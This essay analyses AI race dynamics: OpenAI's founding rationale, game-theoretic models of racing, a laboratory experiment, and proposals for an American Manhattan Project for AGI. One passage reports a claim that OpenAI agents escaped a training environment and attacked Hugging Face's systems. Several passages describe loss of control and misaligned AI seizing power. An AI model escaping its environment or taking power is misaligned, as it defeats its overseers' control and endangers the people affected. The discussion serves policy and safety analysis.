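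Williams's objection applies less easily to OpenAI's founders. George thinks weapons research is wrong, whereas the founders thought AGI could benefit everyone if the right people built it. But they are still responsible for any danger their own company creates. If an OpenAI system caused a disaster, they couldn't excuse it by saying that Google might have caused a similar one, just as a hired killer can't excuse a murder by saying that others wanted the contract.

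Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He thought consequences mattered a great deal, so he could not simply dismiss the excuse. If a scientist refuses a job and someone else does the same work, the refusal prevents no harm directly. The case for refusing must rest largely on side effects, such as its influence on other scientists.

But Glover argued that a contribution to harm still counts even if it is too small to notice. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice what any one bandit took, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry. Similarly, a company that brings AGI forward by a month may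 make no noticeable difference to anyone's safety, but twelve such companies could take away a year of safety research.

The argument also depends on how a newcomer affects everyone else. George can keep the zealous chemist out by taking the laboratory's one vacancy, and he could then work slowly. OpenAI's founders could not displace Google this way, since Google would keep its own laboratory whatever they did, and they could hardly work slowly if they meant to build AGI first.

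Suppose, using invented numbers, that if Google builds AGI alone, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster, whether from an uncontrolled system or from an owner who becomes a dictator. A more careful company would run a risk of only 10 per cent, and it has a 40 per cent chance of beating Google. If its entry changes nothing else, the overall risk falls from 20 to 16 per cent. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds five percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk rises to 21 per cent, so the newcomer has made the world more dangerous despite being the safer company. Its entry reduces the overall risk only if competition adds less than four points.

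The founders would also have to judge their own trustworthiness correctly. People who think unusually well of themselves are the most likely to start such a company, and another group can then make the same argument against them.

### What happened to the competition

OpenAI became a competitor to Google without replacing it, and Google responded by moving faster. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the company merged its two main AI laboratories the following April. It would probably have built more capable chatbots in any case. Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration also became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, and that the administration's policy came to rest on the idea of a race with China.

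Several people from OpenAI then founded competitors. Researchers alarmed at how fast the company was moving left to found Anthropic, which hoped to start a "race to the top" on safety. Musk started xAI in March 2023. In testimony reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman attributed Musk's attacks on OpenAI to jealousy and complained that Musk was trying to beat the company down while starting a competitor. Sutskever left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. George would keep the zealous chemist out of the weapons laboratory by taking the job, but none of these companies drove out the developer that its founders distrusted.

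Adding a competitor could still have been worthwhile if OpenAI had been much safer than Google, but the evidence for that is mixed. The agreement with California lets a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit halt a model's release, and Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026. But *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by campaigners, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years. It also cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These are serious failings, but the report card compares OpenAI with its promises, and the founding argument needs a comparison with Google.

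In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

### The founders' defence and the critics' answer

The founders' best defence is that they were trying to prevent a monopoly. If the main danger was that one company would control AGI, then several competing companies are better than Google alone, and even the firms that broke away from OpenAI count in favour of the plan. Altman and Brockman still argue this way in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), where they wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so they don't think competition is enough by itself.

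OpenAI's defenders can also argue that it never had to build AGI first. Brockman once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes the restructuring, quotes this remark against the company. On this view, OpenAI only needed to stay close enough to the leading developers to influence how AGI arrived. OpenAI says it became a for-profit business because doing so took far more money than donors would give.

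The defence is reasonable as an answer to monopoly, but much weaker on loss of control, because several companies in a hurry can build an uncontrollable system as easily as one, and each has less time to prevent it. Competition has also only partly prevented concentration of power. Altman himself warned in April 2026 of a future in which "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence, and the competition has produced roughly that many contenders.

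The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects the premise that AGI is inevitable. It argues that the belief that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will" gives governments an excuse to do nothing, and that the people most vocal about AI's existential risks have sped up the industry as much as anyone. The institute also doubts that AGI is near, but its argument about inevitability doesn't depend on that. Altman predicted in his email that nobody could stop AI, but the email helped start a company that attracted billions of dollars and several imitators, which helped make his prediction true. When he wrote it, few laboratories were seriously trying to build AGI, and an agreement among them would probably have been easier to reach than it is now.

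## Formal models of an AI race: when does racing pay?

OpenAI's founders could only guess how much their company would make Google hurry. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians have built simple models of AI races to work out how much safety competitors give up and when one of them would do better to hold back. These models can show which assumptions lead to racing, but not how likely a disaster is.

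Most of these models look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is one, since a driver who switches sides alone will crash. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player.

### Skill, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the best-known of these models, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, in four steps:

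1. Chance gives each team a skill level between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.

Suppose one team has a skill of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, so it scores 0.6. A team with a skill of only 1.2 can win by choosing a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.8 but a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

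Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0.5 values a rival's success as much as a coin toss between its own success and a disaster.

The effect of cutting corners also depends on the maximum skill. Cutting corners adds at most one point, so it rarely changes who wins if skill ranges from 0 to 10, but it largely determines the winner if skill ranges only from 0 to 0.5. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of disaster in equilibrium when the maximum skill is 2.

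| Teams and enmity | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first column, a team that lowers its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win in a rival's place, which matters more to it the greater its enmity. It also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those are half of all cases with two teams but only a fifth with five, so each team has less reason to be careful as the number of teams grows. The equilibrium safety level is the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. For five teams with a maximum skill of 2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, which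 leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate, which it had no special reason to do before. When every team also knows its rivals' skill, the leader has to worry about whoever is close behind. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 1, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. The second team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.5, and it would rather do that than let the leader succeed. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3, since the second team would then have to abandon all precautions to win. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so the danger is greatest when the lead is narrow and enmity is high.

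Both patterns have exceptions. With two teams, a maximum skill of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own skill, and falls to 42 per cent when each also knows the other's. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team that cuts safety is then less likely to win. With a maximum skill of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

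In the model behind the result about information, all the teams are racing, and they can learn only how good the others are, not whether a rival has given up. The result is therefore compatible with the history of the atomic bomb, in which better intelligence about Germany would have removed the original reason to hurry. A government might want to know whether China is trying to build AGI at all, and still have reason to fear a public scoreboard showing the two countries a month apart.

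Every team in this model has to compete, so the model is better at showing how dangerous a race would be than whether to join one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses that choice more directly. In its model, each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, they favor speed more and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hit a company whether or not it had competed, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

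This partly supports the colleague who tells George that the weapons laboratory will carry on without him. But in the same model, a company that slows down has more influence than the colleague allowed. If it can convince its competitors that it will be more cautious, they should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. The model also complicates proposals to limit companies' computing power. Giving each company more resources makes disaster less likely when there are few companies, since they spend enough of the extra on safety, but more likely when there are more than the critical number.

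### The prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and the "suicide race"

Advocates of racing usually think of the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Many critics think it is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if the other seems likely to leave.

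The same contest can be either game, depending on the risk of disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from 2026, shows this with a few payoffs. Each side gets 0 if nobody builds AGI, 1 if it wins safely, −1 if its rival wins safely, and −9 if there is a disaster. A side that builds alone always wins, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. With a 5 per cent risk of disaster, building alone is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.5. The tables show only our payoffs, because the rival's are the mirror image.

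| Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0 | −1.40 |
| We build | 0.50 | −0.45 |

Here building is better in both columns. At a risk of 20 per cent it is not.

| Assurance game (20% risk) | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0 | −2.6 |
| We build | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Now we should pause if the rival pauses and build if the rival builds. Pausing becomes the better response to a rival's pause when the risk of disaster exceeds 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent a one-in-ten chance of losing 9 cancels a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 1. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 per cent.

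The post is partly a response to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI because building it and using it are the same act, so the loser cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. That is roughly correct for someone who thinks doom would be only as bad as winning would be good, but few people who take extinction seriously think that.

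Ash's fear of losing still affects how much trust restraint requires, although it doesn't change the point at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. With the payoffs in the second table, pausing is the better choice if the rival is more than 44 per cent likely to pause. If a rival's safe victory were worth −3 instead of −1, that threshold would rise to 62 per cent. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither trusts the other enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a "trust dilemma".

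Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, makes a stronger claim in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). In an arms race, Tegmark writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser. In a "suicide race", both lose massively if either one reaches the finish line. If the risk of disaster is 100 per cent, the payoffs look like this:

| Suicide race (100% risk) | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0 | −9 |
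| We build | −9 | −9 |

Building can never help a country here, so it would have reason to stop even without a treaty. Tegmark therefore expects the United States and China to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft. Each could still go at full speed on "tool AI", meaning controllable AI built for specific purposes. In November 2024, when a congressional commission proposed a crash programme, Tegmark repeated the charge in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024).

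The claim depends on Tegmark's premise that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, which many advocates of racing reject. Tegmark doesn't need certainty, though. At a 95 per cent risk, the contest is technically an assurance game again, but pausing leaves us only 0.05 worse off if the rival builds, while building leaves us 8.5 worse off if the rival would have paused. If the rival is sure to build whenever we do, even a 1 per cent chance that it would pause if we did justifies pausing. At a 20 per cent risk, that chance would have to be about 31 per cent.

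Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more modestly that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country. People can race hard towards a prize that isn't worth having, so the hurry among companies and governments doesn't show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### RAND's model, and a race already under way

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built their model at RAND, an American research organisation where mathematicians developed the original prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose at the same moment, know the same facts and face the same payoffs, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The model has four quantities:

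- *A* is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first.
- *B* is its value to the other country.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first when the other accelerates. It is below one half.
- *c* is the cost of the added danger, which both countries pay if either accelerates.

If both keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from accelerating:

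(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game. In an invented example, *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so accelerating brings a competitive gain of 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. A country facing a cautious rival then does better by accelerating if the danger is 1, but not if it is 3.

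If the rival is already accelerating, however, both countries lose *c* whatever we do, so the danger doesn't affect our choice and we gain 2 by accelerating too. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium in this model however large the danger is. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint requires a shared assessment of the risks and a way for each country to verify what the other is doing.

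The model also has a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If it doesn't arrive in a round, both countries collect the ordinary returns on their AI investments. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is likely to be many rounds away and steady development earns more than haste in the meantime. Suppose the numbers are as above, the danger is 1, and AGI has an even chance of arriving in any round. A country then keeps to the baseline only if doing so earns at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance of arrival is only 10 per cent, a difference of 0.11 is enough. This result is not very encouraging, because AI companies currently seem to earn more by hurrying.

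If countries can punish each other, restraint can survive even when one would gain in the short term by accelerating alone. Each keeps to the baseline as long as the other does, and accelerates for good once the other has cheated. When AGI is distant enough, this works if countries do better per round when both keep to the baseline than when both accelerate. It also requires each country to be able to detect the other's cheating.

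Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race that has already begun, in which each player decides when to deploy AGI and assumes the other will rush to deploy. Suppose deployment carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster whoever does it. If we deploy first, we have a 70 per cent chance of the prize. If we wait, the rival deploys and we have no chance of it. The risk of disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, whether the disaster would kill a thousand people or everyone. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse. A serious accident would not stop such a race, because the prize would still go to whoever came first. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, or sharing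 the prize so that coming second is less terrible.

Tan and Tegmark both use the word "suicide" but reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether the prospect of a worse disaster would stop countries from racing. Tegmark thinks countries that understood the danger would stop, while Tan thinks understanding it would make no difference once each expects the other to go ahead. They disagree largely because Tan builds the rival premise into the game.

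The cancellation also requires that a second racer adds no danger. In RAND's model two accelerating countries are exactly as dangerous as one, and Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that others might change. Suppose that the second country's acceleration adds another 3 to the danger in the example above. Joining the race then gains a country 2 but adds 3 in danger, so it should hold back even if its rival is already racing. Armstrong and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this, since in their model the leader cuts safety because the second team is close behind.

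Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, relax the assumption in another way. A state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of losing control of superintelligence, while a state that pauses runs none but might still win. Pausing against a racing rival therefore lowers the overall risk a little. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where small differences in capability matter a great deal, their formulas give these results:

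- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each pauses if it trusts the other to.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Restraint becomes easier if nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence, because a state that sprints can no longer count on winning. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

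A fourth outcome is possible when one state is well ahead. The leader may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it would otherwise almost certainly lose. If the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states are equally safe, this happens when losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

Roussel and colleagues describe their result as a case for a moratorium, and two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. But a state that "pauses" in their model can still be the first to build superintelligence. Pausing there means developing with every precaution, which is easier for a government to accept than a ban.

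Giving countries more options can also make the outcome worse. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the basic game both choose sabotage, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike adds to the instability. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

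### What people did in a laboratory race

All these models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each participant playing a company in a technology race. In every round a participant chose Safe, which advanced the company one step, or Unsafe, which advanced it one and a half steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units.

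The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the task. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

The experiment did not support either of the predictions the researchers had made beforehand, that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 and that people who disliked risk in general would choose Unsafe less often. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When the two players were level and the participant had last played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 per cent.

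The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just played Safe, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

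The copying fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma between perfectly rational players, who would race whatever the other side did. But it is limited evidence about governments, which have advisers, spies and months to decide. The experiment also left out the most important feature of Tan's model, the risk that one side's recklessness ruins both, because a setback hurt only the player who had won. No experiment of this kind has shown how people behave under that risk.

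### A break-even calculation

The following example uses invented numbers to show how confident a country would have to be that its rival would also hold back for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose we value our own safe victory at 1, the rival's safe victory at *v*, mutual restraint at 0.9, and a disaster at 0. If we race, we have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 30 per cent whoever wins. If we hold back and the rival doesn't, the rival builds AGI alone with a 15 per cent risk of disaster.

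The value of racing is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average value of the two possible victories:

0.7 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2*v*)

With *v* = 0.3, this is 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.602. The value of restraint depends on the chance *r* that the rival also holds back:

0.9*r* + 0.85*v*(1 − *r*)

With *v* = 0.3, this is 0.255 + 0.645*r*. Restraint is better when that is more than 0.602, so *r* must be greater than 0.347 ÷ 0.645, or about 54 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for someone who fears the rival's victory less, and for someone who thinks racing is more dangerous.

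| Value of rival's safe victory | Risk of disaster in a race | Value of racing | Value of restraint if the rival builds | Chance of reciprocity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.602 | 0.255 | 54% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.658 | 0.595 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.344 | 0.255 | 14% |

Someone who starts from the first row therefore moves much closer to restraint if they fear the rival less or the race more. The threshold also depends on the chance of winning. If racing won only 60 per cent of the time, the threshold in the first row would fall from 54 to 39 per cent.

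If *v*, the value of the rival's victory, is more than about 0.79, restraint is better even against a rival who is certain to build AGI. In the first row, this is also true if a race carries a risk of more than about 70 per cent. Anyone who thinks extinction would be far worse than domination by China would put *v* close to 1.

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, tried to estimate such quantities, including how long each country would take to build transformative AI and how likely extinction would be under each. The calculation drew many random values from a range for each quantity and averaged the results, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. To niplav's surprise, racing came out better than leaving the field to China. But campaigning for an international project came out better than racing if it had a 20 per cent chance of success. Different ranges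 could easily change both results, though the pattern matches the example above, in which restraint is a poor choice if nobody reciprocates and can become a good one at quite modest odds.

The example leaves out a lot. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, although American companies also race each other, and it ignores the chance that a race leads to war. It assumes that both sides are equally likely to cause a disaster in a race, although an advocate might say that American developers would be more careful. It omits the option of racing while the rival holds back, which is the temptation that creates a prisoner's dilemma. It also takes the chance of reciprocity as given, while a real government would have to estimate it from evidence about its rival.

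The example also assumes that restraint is irreversible, so a country that is deceived loses the race. If it could instead detect the cheating and rejoin the race with a 60 per cent chance of winning and the usual 30 per cent risk, unreciprocated restraint would be worth 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.504, up from 0.255, and the threshold in the first row would fall from 54 per cent to about 25. Reliable monitoring could therefore make restraint worthwhile even for a country that thinks its rival will probably cheat.

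## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before any rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner had published the fullest argument for such a programme five months earlier. He was confident about how much a lead is worth and how dangerous it is to hurry, two questions that models of an AI race leave open.

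### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after OpenAI fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the 165-page work. The fund gave him a reason to want other investors to believe his forecasts, though he also stood to lose money if they were wrong.

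He found it "strikingly plausible" that companies would build AGI by 2027. *Summary of Situational Awareness* puts superintelligence about a year later, after AGI has sped up AI research. According to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, superintelligence would then speed up every other science, perhaps fitting a hundred years of discoveries into a decade.

At that rate, a country one year ahead in AI could be about ten years ahead in weapons research. Aschenbrenner concluded that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". But a lead of six months would equal only five years of ordinary progress, which isn't obviously enough to overcome a nuclear power. A lead of months is decisive only if progress is even faster, or if the leader uses its better AI to pull further ahead.

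In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on the contest with China, Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He thought China could catch up by stealing. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that "key AGI breakthroughs" would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the finished system without paying to train it. American safety precautions would then do little good, because the thief could run the same system without them. The risk of theft was one of his main reasons for wanting the government to take over the leading laboratories.

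Aschenbrenner also thought the lead would provide time for safety work. A country two years ahead could spend six months on alignment and still be well in front, while a country two months ahead could not. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him on this point, since the leader in it becomes more careful as its lead grows. Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is the best argument for racing, because it presents a lead as a way to make AGI safer.

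A country can extend its lead without developing AI faster. If the United States stopped China from stealing its models, its lead would grow, and it would still have as much time as before to study each generation of AI. Aschenbrenner's argument for better security is therefore stronger than his argument for a crash programme, although the two usually appear together.

Aschenbrenner's plan also needs a government that will protect the lead and later use it to work on safety. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI as a matter of national security, but it has since loosened its export controls.

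### The commission's evidence

The commission made the AGI programme its top recommendation. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked the commission's report for evidence of this. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages that recommend the American programme. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

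The report does note that China wants to lead the world in AI. Lovely traced this ambition to the 2017 plan that had worried Musk. The plan aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030, about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. A commercial forecast already put the Chinese market at $155 billion by then and the American market at $224 billion. The target looks like ordinary industrial policy, since a government that expected AGI to transform its economy would presumably have aimed much higher.

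Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. These are embarrassing, but we can learn little about China from them. The commission's definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. People running a programme with that definition would not know whether to match human abilities or far exceed them, so they could not tell when they had finished.

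Lovely claims only that the commission gave no evidence that China is racing, not that China isn't. The commission's defenders could answer that the United States should get AGI first whatever China is doing, since someone will build it eventually. But that argument gives much less reason to hurry, and it would make the programme an attempt to gain supremacy over China, which is harder to justify than defence against it.

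Katzke and Futerman observed a month later that the proposal had not yet changed American policy much. Most politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without a crash programme for superintelligence.

### Could a faster race be a safer one?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason in her chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win, whereas Kreps thinks faster development could make both countries safer. In her view, the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when neither government knows how far the other has got.

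Spies and satellites can't measure progress in software as easily as they can count missiles. This uncertainty worsens the security dilemma and may tempt a government to attack before it falls too far behind. Kreps compares the situation to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which gives governments a long time in which they could make similar mistakes.

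AGI might then help governments avoid them. It could forecast the economic damage from sanctions or estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade. If both governments used similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other. Kreps proposes that governments and companies build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them. She considers a single system under the United Nations unrealistic.

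An invented example shows the argument's appeal and its main weakness. If each year before AGI carries a 2 per cent risk of war, the total risk is about 40 per cent over 25 years and about 10 per cent over five. But if racing raises the yearly risk to 10 per cent, the total risk over five years is also about 40 per cent. Kreps therefore has to show that racing would not make each year much more dangerous.

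Kreps's argument also assumes that governments can see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power each project uses. Racing makes this less likely, because each side wants to hide its methods. She concedes that a country that is open while its rival is secretive could put itself at a disadvantage.

Miles Brundage, who writes in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to sometimes hold a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change but attributes some of it to competition.

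Kreps's argument is also hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's. A clear view of a rival's progress may be reassuring if AGI mainly improves forecasting, but if AGI will let the winner dominate the loser, the side that is behind can use that view to time an attack.

### The Manhattan trap

Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions, but argue that anyone who believes them should be afraid of racing.

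If China believed that American superintelligence could disable its nuclear missiles, it would have a reason to attack American data centres before the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it has no reason to race for it, and the United States has no race to win.
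- The United States hides its project. But the project would need huge data centres and power supplies, which China would probably notice.
- China expects to win. But then the race must be very close, so the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

Better security would not remove the problem. China can keep up without paying for most of the research if it can steal American models, but if it can't, it may decide that only force will stop the project. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war, though players in a game risk much less than governments do.

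Advocates can reply that companies can build superintelligence even if their government does not understand it. Chinese companies might race for profit while officials in Beijing paid little attention to the military implications. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, which makes a preventive war less likely. The United States would then have a reason to hurry and less reason to fear an attack. This reply identifies a real gap in the argument, but an American programme named after the Manhattan Project could easily persuade Chinese officials to start paying attention.

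The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous, because the system could defeat any army. It would also be unusually hard to control. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, since gradual progress would give other countries time to keep up or intervene. A sudden jump would leave developers little time to check whether safety methods that worked on weaker systems still work.

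Aschenbrenner answers that the leader can pause before the jump and use its lead to solve the problem. This works only if developers recognise the danger in time and the rival neither catches up nor attacks during the pause.

The third danger is that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, the head of the project or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country would have over China. Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", but the American constitution assumes that no person or institution can overpower all the others. Katzke and Futerman argue that the system would have to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. People would need time and public debate to decide which principles it should follow, but a race encourages speed and secrecy.

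A government project under congressional oversight may be safer than leaving superintelligence to a private company, as an advocate could argue. But this is an argument for public control, which Congress could impose without a race.

Katzke and Futerman concede that a government concerned only with its own survival might still build superintelligence. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement could change this by making a Chinese project less likely, provided that each country could check on the other.

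Katzke and Futerman think such checks are feasible because a superintelligence project would need large data centres and would be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. They draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are less hopeful about checking AI in general. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. If companies reach superintelligence by gradually improving the models they already sell, a superintelligence project may be much harder to recognise than Katzke and Futerman expect.

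### Higher costs and a smaller prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share many of these worries, but their argument does not depend on any single kind of disaster. They describe five:

- Misaligned AI takes power.
- A small group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions weaken societies until they collapse.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI in order to stay competitive, until they no longer control their own institutions.

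Alignment research directly addresses only the risk of misaligned AI taking power. Suppose, for illustration, that this and four other disasters each have an independent 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance of at least one is then about 23 per cent, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 19 per cent.

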